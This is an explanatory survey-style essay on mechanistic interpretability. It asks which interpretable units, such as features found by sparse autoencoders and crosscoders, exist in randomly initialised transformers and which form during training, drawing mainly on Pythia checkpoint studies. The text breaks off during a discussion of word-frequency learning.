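# Which interpretable units in neural networks arise only through training

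## Units, checkpoints and what counts as present before training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies how the function should do this, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. Much of their work is identifying interpretable units, which are parts of the network's computation that a person can label, such as a component that marks plural nouns or one that copies a word from earlier in the text.

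Training does not seem to create all of these units, since networks with random weights appear to contain some of them too. Others form early in training, and still others much later. Which group a unit falls into depends a good deal on what counts as evidence that it is present.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models with the transformer architecture. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, with 512 numbers per vector in a small model and 4,096 in a larger one. At each position in the text, the token's embedding starts a running total, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual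 stream h after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has gone in. Apart from some rescaling, the last hidden state is therefore the embedding plus a long sum of contributions, and one can ask what each component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key at every position up to and including t, and converts these dot products into weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the stream at t. This attention is causal, meaning that no position receives information from a later one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each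 position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

The readout, or unembedding matrix, follows the last layer and has one row per token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the last hidden state, and these scores determine the predicted probabilities.

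Before training, the weight matrices hold randomly drawn values. For each update, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to raise that probability, and adjusts all the weights slightly.

### Neurons, heads and directions

An interpretable unit can be a neuron, which is one of the numbers inside an MLP after the nonlinear function. It can also be an attention head that does something describable, such as attending to the previous token. A third kind is a direction in activation space, a vector whose dot product with the network's activations is large when the input has some property and small otherwise. A direction labeled with such a property is called a feature.

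A neuron is a direction that lies along one axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the axes matter inside an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Nothing singles out the axes in the residual stream, so one could rotate every vector there, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and have the same model with different axes.

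Neurons would be the most convenient unit, but many are polysemantic, meaning they are active on unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

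Storing more features than dimensions works when the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which a single number h stores two features, with +1 for one and −1 for the other. Taking the positive parts of h and −h recovers both, except when both features are present and cancel to zero. If each is independently present in one input in a hundred, this happens in one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense inputs, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest, but at 90 percent sparsity it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

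Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. For example, two perpendicular feature directions at 45 degrees to two neurons' axes make both neurons polysemantic, even though the features don't overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, the task is to find the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation vector x into feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

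f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, the b's are constants that the SAE learns, and d_i is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared error falls as the copy becomes more accurate, while the second term, an L1 penalty, rises with every active feature. The dictionary usually has many more features than the space it describes has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to a layer of 512 neurons.

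Suppose the space has two dimensions and the dictionary has three unit directions at 120 degrees to each other: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same directions, with no constants and λ = 0.1. For the activation x = (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero and the decoder returns (2, 0), so the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, so that x = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right two features but at half their true strength. The loss is 0.25 for the error plus 0.1 for the penalty.

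The penalty also distorts feature strengths. For (2, 0), a strength of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 2. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 64 times as many features as dimensions and k = 32.

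An SAE returns a dictionary no matter what it is fitted to, and the dictionary is not unique. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Dictionaries fitted separately to different checkpoints also number their features differently, which makes training harder to study. The usual remedy is a crosscoder, which fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once.

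### The Pythia checkpoints

Finding out when a unit appears requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a subfield that studies them, and the standard models for this work are the Pythia suite. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each version of the data, all eight sizes processed the same text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at the same step cannot come from the data. Smaller models were added to the suite later, down to the 14-million-parameter model that *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows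 through training.

Every model has 154 checkpoints: the random weights at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4, doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step is one update on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total.

| Step | Tokens processed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 billion | 0.09% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
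| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.40% |
| 10,000 | 20.97 billion | 6.99% |
| 143,000 | 299.89 billion | 100% |

Here, an untrained model is one at step 0, a briefly trained model is one within roughly the first 2 percent of training (up to about step 2,900), and a fully trained model is the final checkpoint. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a unit's formation. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a unit that is missing at step 512 and present at step 1,000 formed at some point in that interval, which covers about a billion tokens of text.

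### Four tests of presence

Researchers use at least four kinds of evidence that a unit is present, and they can disagree about the same checkpoint.

One test is whether a probe can decode the property. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label such as "singular" or "plural" from the model's activations. Success can mean that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, or that the probe memorized its examples. In 512 dimensions, a linear probe can separate nearly any arrangement of 100 words under any labels, so it will fit even the random embeddings of an untrained model. Testing the probe on words it was not trained on, and comparing its accuracy with that of a control probe trained on random labels, guards against mistaking memorization for information in the activations.

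Another test is to check whether an SAE dictionary contains a feature for the property. This is attractive because nobody has to name the property in advance, but the test has the weaknesses of SAEs. A missing feature may only mean that the dictionary was too small or divided the property up differently.

Removal asks for more. Here the experimenter deletes the unit and looks for a change in behaviour. For a head this can mean setting its output to zero. For a direction w it means subtracting the part of each activation h that lies along w:

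h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the test of deleting a property that a probe had found and measuring the effect on the model's output, because a model may carry information it never uses. Deleting anything can do damage, so the drop in performance has to exceed the drop from deleting the same amount of random information, and restoring the property should reverse it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes both checks. An unchanged output does not prove that the model never used the property, because a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can take over.

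The last test is whether the model expresses the property in its output, for instance by scoring "are" higher than "is" after a plural subject. This test doesn't require examining the model's internals.

A linear probe can find information in a model's hidden state that the model does not use in its output. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested Pythia-6.9B on 320 short prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the right continuation is "are" and the wrong one is "is". At step 512, a linear probe on the last hidden state told singular from plural subjects with almost perfect accuracy. Probes on the bare prompt tokens or on random numbers stayed near chance, and the cross-validation kept prompts with the same noun in the same fold, so memorized nouns do not explain the result. Yet the model's own choice between the two verbs was at chance, even when He and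 colleagues replaced the readout with the best one from any other intermediate checkpoint.

These results are consistent because the probe can use any direction that separates the two classes, while the choice between "are" and "is" depends only on the hidden state's dot product with the difference between the readout rows for those words. If plural subjects give a hidden state of (1, 0), singular subjects give (−1, 0), and the difference between the rows is (0, 1), the dot product is zero in both cases. The state then contains the subject's number, but this information doesn't affect the choice. Subject number was therefore present at 0.36 percent of training by the probe test and absent by the output test.

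Whether a unit counts as present in an untrained model depends almost entirely on the test used. The model's readout is random, so its predictions show no competence that an output test could detect or that removing a unit could damage. Only a probe or a dictionary has much chance of finding anything at step 0. A researcher who requires causal evidence will therefore conclude that training creates almost every unit, but this result reveals little about random networks.

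### Three readings of "only through training"

In a modest sense, a unit arises only through training if it is absent from the random networks that researchers have examined. This claim covers only those networks and the tests used on them. The step-0 checkpoint of a Pythia model, for example, is a single random draw of the weights. Other experiments use re-randomized models, which replace a trained model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to both kinds and found many features that fit a short description, most of them tied to one token or a few. They did not find the shift towards less token-bound features that trained models show in later layers, though a different method might.

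Saying that a unit arises only through training can also mean that it is too improbable to occur by chance in any random network. If each weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, any finite setting of the weights is possible, so random initialization could in principle produce a fully trained model. But in 512 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.5 with a given one is below one in 10²⁷. About one random direction in 85 has a cosine of at least 0.1. Claims of improbability therefore depend heavily on how exactly one specifies the unit, because a faint version may be common in random networks even when a clean version is extremely unlikely.

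On the strongest reading, a unit arises only through training if it depends on facts about the data that random weights cannot contain. A head that attends to the previous token has no such dependence, since it does the same thing in every language. If random networks lack one, the reason can only be that it is improbable. A direction for plural nouns does depend on the data, because "keys" and "judges" belong together and "cabinet" does not only as a matter of English, and the initial weights are statistically independent of English. Random weights could still line up the plurals by chance, but they are no more likely to do so than to line up any other equally large set of words, and without the data no one could tell which weights had done it. Pythia's step-0 network does depend slightly on the data, because its developers used a tokenizer fitted to the Pile, so the division of text into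 tokens already reflects which strings are common.

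## The view that many interpretable units need no training

Training may create far fewer interpretable units than it seems to. People usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and text itself is full of regularities because words recur and related words appear together. A network with random weights preserves much of this structure. It gives a token the same embedding every time and transforms that embedding in a fixed way, so some directions in its activations will correlate with particular words. Anyone who looks at the passages that activate such a direction will find a clear pattern and call the direction interpretable.

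Some support for this view comes from features that crosscoders find at initialization, from positional information in random networks, and from untrained image networks. The most direct evidence comes from Heap and colleagues, who applied the standard tools for finding and grading features to untrained transformers. If those tools measure what training creates, they should give much worse results on untrained transformers than on trained ones.

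### How automated scoring works

A dictionary can hold hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced a pipeline in which language models write the labels and then check them. The check that Heap and colleagues relied on most is called fuzzing, and it works as follows:

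1. The pipeline runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text (10 million tokens in the original version) and records where each feature is active.
2. A language model, the explainer, receives passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The explainer writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
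3. The pipeline takes new passages and marks tokens in them. In some passages it marks the tokens on which the feature is active, and in others it marks tokens on which the feature is inactive.
4. A language model acting as scorer receives the description and the new passages, and decides for each passage whether the marks fit the description.
5. The pipeline measures how well these decisions separate the correctly marked passages from the others.

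If a feature's description is "the color black", the passage "a black coat hung by the door" is correct when "black" is marked and incorrect when "door" is marked. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which uses the same method, gives the scorer 50 passages of each kind, five at a time. The result is usually an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random correct passage gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

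In a related check, detection, the scorer sees passages without marks and judges only whether each one contains the feature. The two checks can give different results. Suppose a feature is active only on "the" in mathematical writing, and the explainer describes it as "the word 'the'". This description does well on fuzzing, because the scorer can use it to identify which token should be marked, but badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains the word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both checks for this reason.

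*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to details of the scoring pipeline, so a score of 0.85 from one pipeline may not mean the same as 0.85 from another. Comparisons between networks are safer when a single pipeline scores all of them, as in the experiment by Heap and colleagues.

### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to the residual stream of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE processed 100 million tokens of web text, and the pipeline scored 100 randomly chosen features from each.

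They did this for five versions of each model: the fully trained model, the untrained model at step 0, a model with new random values in every weight matrix, a model re-randomized except for its trained embeddings and readout, and a control. The control kept all the trained layers but replaced the embedding with fresh random noise at every position, so "house" had a different vector each time it occurred.

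In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random networks scored lower than the trained one in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell from early to late layers in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but not in the 1-billion model. Detection scores followed a similar pattern, so the weakness of fuzzing with common words does not explain the result.

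Heap and colleagues also publish individual scores for sixteen randomly chosen features from each version of the largest model. The scores average 0.85 for the trained network, 0.84 for step 0, 0.87 for each of the re-randomized networks and 0.49 for the control.

The main pattern held when they fitted SAEs to a billion tokens instead of 100 million and when they varied the dictionary size. They suggest that scores rise with model size because a larger model gets a larger dictionary, whose features can be more specific. With 64 features per dimension, the dictionary has 32,768 features for the 70-million-parameter model and 262,144 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this explanation fits poorly with another of their tests, in which they reduced the 1-billion-parameter model's dictionary to two features per dimension and allowed only four features to be active at once. The SAE rebuilt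 the activations much less accurately, yet its features scored about as well as before.

The control scores at chance even though its weights are trained, while networks with no trained weights score well. High scores therefore seem to require that a token has the same vector each time it occurs, but they do not require that the layers have learned anything. The comparison is imperfect because the control's layers receive inputs unlike any in their training.

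Two examples show how a feature in a random network can get an impressive label. At step 0, one first-layer feature is described as representing established guidelines, regulations and standards, with a score of 0.84. The passages that activate it most all contain the word "rules". A layer 12 feature in a re-randomized network is described as tracking body parts and objects held in the hand, with a score of 0.92, but it is active mainly on the word "hand". In both cases the explainer paraphrased the meaning of one English word, and the network provided only a distinct vector for that word.

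A bad description can still get a high score. In one re-randomized network, the description "polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.95 for a feature whose five published examples all show the letters "cou" inside words such as "couple" and "Découvrir".

### Two explanations for structure in random networks

Heap and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. Random layers may preserve sparse structure already in their input, or may add to it.

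The case for preservation is simple algebra. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few feature directions plus a little noise:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, z lists the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros, and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

x′ = Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The new vector has the same form, with the columns of WD as its directions and WΣWᵀ as its noise covariance, but z has not changed. If only features 3 and 7 were present before the multiplication, only those two are present after it. A random W may push some directions closer together and make them harder to separate, but it does not make the description less sparse.

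The input to a language model is an extreme case of this. Exactly one of about 50,000 tokens is present at each position, so z contains a single 1 and D is the embedding matrix. In the smallest of these models, D has about 50,000 directions in 512 dimensions. This is true whether the embeddings are trained or random, so even a network with entirely random weights has a feature for every token in its vocabulary before attention mixes the positions.

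Algebra alone is not enough to extend the argument to attention and the nonlinear part of the MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but the current token's vector remains part of the residual stream. For the MLP, Heap and colleagues used toy experiments. They generated 10,000 points from three sparse features, compressed them into two dimensions, and passed them through a small MLP with random weights. Before the MLP, the points lay mostly along three arms, one for each feature. Afterwards, the arms were still visible and had fewer points between them, which suggests that the random network had sharpened the structure.

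A larger experiment compared Gaussian noise with data built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. On the original data, SAEs with a suitable penalty recovered the true feature directions almost perfectly, and they needed a much less sparse code to describe the noise equally well. This difference nearly disappeared after both datasets passed through a random MLP. The outputs were fairly sparse in both cases, even though the noise contained no features. Heap and colleagues saw a similar effect with GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. A random MLP made both these vectors and matching Gaussian noise easier to describe with few active features.

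They do not settle which explanation accounts for more of the result in transformers, but the two are not equally useful for interpretability. Sparse structure that a network makes out of noise has no connection to words, so nobody could label it. A random layer may sharpen the features that represent tokens, but the input has to supply the tokens' identities. The control supports this, since its features became unreadable when its embeddings stopped identifying tokens.

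### Token entropy and abstraction

A network that has a feature for every word has not necessarily represented anything about what the words mean. Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract features that random ones lack, and looked for a simple way to measure this. They took the passages that activate a feature most strongly and calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

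H = −Σ p_t log p_t

This measure is zero for a feature that activates on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The published values appear to be rescaled, because features active on many unrelated tokens reach only about 0.5.

Across the models, entropy rises with depth in the trained network and stays low in the random ones. The sixteen published features from each version of the 6.9-billion model give the following averages, which are rough because the samples are so small:

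| Version | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomized, all weights | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings and readout kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

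In the later layers of this sample, the trained network's features score lower than those of the random networks. A ranking by fuzzing score alone would put the random networks ahead, because a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

Entropy alone does not distinguish the trained network from the control either, since both average 0.52 in the later layers. An abstract feature should be active on many tokens and still fit a short description, so identifying one requires both measures. In the trained network, one layer-16 feature is active on numbers in addresses and similar references, with an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. Another, in layer 20, is active on the beginnings of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. None of the 48 features from random networks comes close on both measures. Only three have an entropy above 0.2, and the highest score among those is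 0.80.

Heap and colleagues found the same pattern in their full samples from the largest model. In the random networks, features that were active on more tokens generally had worse descriptions. This trend was weaker in the trained network, which also had a group of features that were active on many tokens and had good descriptions.

A high score together with high entropy is good evidence of abstraction, but low entropy doesn't prove that a feature is simple. One dictionary that Bricken and colleagues fitted to a trained one-layer model has over a hundred features that are mainly active on "the", each in a different context. All of them would have an entropy near zero, even though telling the contexts apart requires more than recognizing the word.

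On this evidence, the view is right about token-level features but wrong if it extends to concept-level ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that good average scores do not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

### Earlier comparisons with random models

Two earlier studies seem to contradict the finding that random networks score well. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their arrangement. They then fitted a dictionary to the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could find no sensible description for them.

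In this study's appendix, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each feature and then predicted how active the feature would be on new tokens. The median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Heap and colleagues describe the study differently, citing it as a case where automated scores separated a trained network from a random one.

The reason was single-token features, which Bricken and colleagues defined as features whose activation peaked on the same token in all 20 of their top examples. The shuffled network had more of these features, and they were purer, with even their weakest activations often falling on that one token. Among the remaining features, the trained network's scored higher, while the shuffled network's scored about as badly as individual polysemantic neurons. The study therefore agrees with the later results on Pythia when the two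 groups are considered separately.

Human graders scored the trained network higher, partly because the grading scheme awarded up to 3 of its 14 points for whether a feature's effect on the model's output matched its description. A shuffled network could earn these points only by luck.

This effect on the output is still worth testing separately. An SAE is fitted to activations without any information about how later weights use them. If a feature is active on Arabic text and also raises the scores of Arabic tokens, the match must come from the network, because regularities in the text alone could not produce it. Bricken and colleagues had Claude judge from a feature's description which tokens the feature would promote. Claude's median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, or chance, for the shuffled one.

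The other study used board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, fitted SAEs to small transformers that predict the next move in lists of chess or Othello moves. The rules of a game make it possible to specify in advance what a good dictionary should contain. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues defined 768 properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". They then measured coverage:

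Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_i F₁(i, g)

Here G is the set of properties. A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and F₁(i, g) measures how well feature i being on predicts property g, with 1 for a perfect match. Coverage is the average of each property's highest F₁ score across features.

Heap and colleagues report that dictionaries from the trained board-game models did considerably better than those from models with random weights. They attribute the contrast with their own results to the data. A concept in language often has its own rare word, so sparse structure in the text corresponds to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) need not be rare.

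But the two experiments also scored features differently. Fuzzing gives a high score to any feature that someone can describe, including one for a single word. Coverage counts only properties on a fixed list, none of which can be read directly from the move lists. To determine whether a knight is on f3, for example, the network must keep track of much earlier moves. A random network might therefore have many describable features for individual moves and still have poor coverage. Separating the effect of the data from that of the test would require a similar list of properties for language, scored on both trained and random models.

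### Randomizing the dictionary instead

Scores can also mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with the network, because the SAE has random starting values of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and three kinds of restricted SAE:

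- A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder measures each feature along a fixed random direction, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

Restricted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.87 on interpretability, measured as accuracy on a detection task, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. A probe that predicted a concept from a single feature scored 0.69 with restricted SAEs and 0.72 with ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts by changing feature strengths, restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72.

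Korznikov and colleagues say this matches ordinary SAEs, which is a slight overstatement. Out of 30 comparisons for each measure, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

The kind of restriction also makes a large difference. The soft-frozen decoder, the least random of the three, came closest to the ordinary SAE on reconstruction and interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of 0.8 or more with any given true feature. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still turn far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen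 decoder can learn a good deal.

With a frozen decoder, the directions are random, but interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is the strictest test of these scores, and it gave much weaker results, with only about 30 percent of features scoring above 0.7.

Gemma had already been trained in every case, so these SAEs don't show that an untrained network can have interpretable units. If a random direction in Gemma's activations tracks a topic, the topic may be easy to find because Gemma learned to represent it. Randomizing the dictionary tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned, while randomizing the network, as Heap and colleagues did, tests whether it depends on what the network learned.

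Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, the k-strongest design that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43 percent.

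That design found nearly every feature when all were equally common, but mostly the common ones in the more realistic setting. An SAE fitted to a random network could therefore miss rare features that are present, so a feature's absence from the SAE's dictionary is weak evidence that training created that feature.

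## The view that training creates most units in a regular order

A trained network may still contain the describable features it had when its weights were random, or training may have replaced nearly all of them. Researchers test this by following individual features from the first checkpoint to the last.

Researchers who have studied this question mostly report that training creates the units they find. In its strongest form, the view is that most features in the middle layers of a trained model were absent from its initial random weights. These features begin to form in a short period near the start of training and then persist. They also appear in the same order from model to model, with features for single words first and broader ones later.

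The most detailed evidence comes from the Pythia models. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues used crosscoders to fit one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B.

### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder to compare the layers of a model, or a model with its fine-tuned version. Applied to checkpoints, it works as follows:

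1. Every checkpoint processes the same text. For each token, this gives one activation vector x_t per checkpoint t.
2. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix W_t. The crosscoder multiplies each x_t by its encoder, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. The outcome is a single list of feature strengths f that all the checkpoints share.
3. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which contains a vector d_{i,t} for every feature i. The decoder uses the shared strengths to rebuild that checkpoint's activations.

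In symbols:

f_i = ReLU(Σ_t W_t x_t + b)_i

x̂_t = b_t + Σ_i f_i d_{i,t}

Training minimizes the reconstruction error at all checkpoints plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i f_i ‖d_{i,t}‖

The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector. If it counted strength alone, training could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by shrinking all strengths and lengthening all decoder vectors.

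The checkpoints share the strengths, so a feature has the same index and responds to the same tokens at every checkpoint, while its direction and length can change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a feature as the same one if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes.

The length of d_{i,t}, the decoder norm, indicates how strongly checkpoint t represents the feature. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on the word "keys", and the activations at some checkpoint contain a matching component of length s. If the decoder vector points in the same direction as that component and has length n, it contributes (s − n)² + λn to the loss at that checkpoint. With λ = 0.1, the best length is s − 0.05, so a checkpoint with s = 1 gets a norm of 0.95. At a checkpoint without the component, s is 0 and any positive length adds both error and penalty, so the norm falls to zero.

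The same calculation also gives a norm of zero to a checkpoint with s = 0.04, even though the feature is faintly present there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this kind of penalty had made many features look exclusive to a chat model when its base model also had them.

Ge and colleagues used a penalty that is steep near zero but levels off for strong contributions, so it barely shrinks them. They also added a threshold that turns off a feature at any checkpoint where its strength times its decoder norm is too small. As a result, absent features keep a small positive norm.

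To check that the decoder norm reflects how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on a smaller dictionary of 6,144 features. For each feature and checkpoint, a probe learned to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the crosscoder feature was active. The probe's error should be low where the checkpoint represents the feature strongly. Across checkpoints, the correlation between a feature's probe error and its decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 between features. The norm is therefore a good guide to when a given feature is stronger or weaker. The check provides less evidence about when a feature is absent, because a correlation does not identify the norm below which a feature is undetectable.

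### Initialization and emergent features

Ge and colleagues studied the middle of each model, at layer 6 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. Their largest crosscoder, trained on the smaller model, had 98,304 features. It had an encoder and a decoder for each of 32 checkpoints, which gave it about 4.8 billion weights, roughly thirty times as many as the model. The checkpoints were all 20 that Pythia has before step 10,000 and 12 from the remaining 93 percent of training.

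Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features had a substantial decoder norm at step 0, which dropped suddenly near step 128, recovered, and then declined gradually. Emergent features started with a norm near zero and began to grow around step 1,000, or 0.7 percent of the way through training. They peaked at different times, and a few appeared only late. Some grew abruptly and others slowly.

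Most emergent features persist. Ge and colleagues measured a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm exceeds 0.3, and most lifetimes covered more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. That is at least 20 of the 32 checkpoints, and only 21 are at step 1,000 or later. A typical emergent feature must therefore have passed the threshold by step 2,000, within the first 1.4 percent of training, and stayed above it almost without interruption.

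The features' directions also change. A feature's decoder vectors from before and after step 1,000 are nearly orthogonal on average, while later vectors turn more slowly and stay recognizably similar to those just after step 1,000. The measurement covers emergent features, whose early vectors are close to zero. The early directions may therefore be arbitrary, in which case we would expect a large turn even if training did not rebuild the representation from scratch.

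The emergent features also affect the model's output. In Pythia-160M, deleting a few tens of features disrupted tasks such as subject-verb agreement far more than deleting the same number of random features. Features that rank high on this test therefore contribute to the model's performance, rather than only correlating with patterns in the text.

The timing was much the same in two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, and with a crosscoder fitted to different text. In a GPT-2 model from Stanford, emergent features also began to grow around step 1,000, but initialization features peaked later than in Pythia. Ge and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's position embeddings, which are so large at first that they dominate the activations and make the word features look small.

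The claim that training creates most features is well supported for the middle of the network but wrong for its first layers. When Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to all twelve layers of Pythia-160M, most of the middle layers resembled layer 6, but most features in layers 0 and 1 existed from initialization. These two layers are close to the embeddings, where a feature for a single token needs little computation.

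### Word frequencies first, features afterwards

The training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the model spends this time learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. They call this the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase.

A model can reduce its loss by learning only how often each token occurs. If a language had three tokens that made up a half, a quarter and a quarter of all text, a model that always predicted those shares would have an average loss of 1.5 bits. This is the entropy of the distribution, and the lowest loss possible for a model that ignores context. A model that also learns how often each token follows each other token can reach a lower loss, the entropy of the next token given the current one.

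Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions P with the true frequencies Q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

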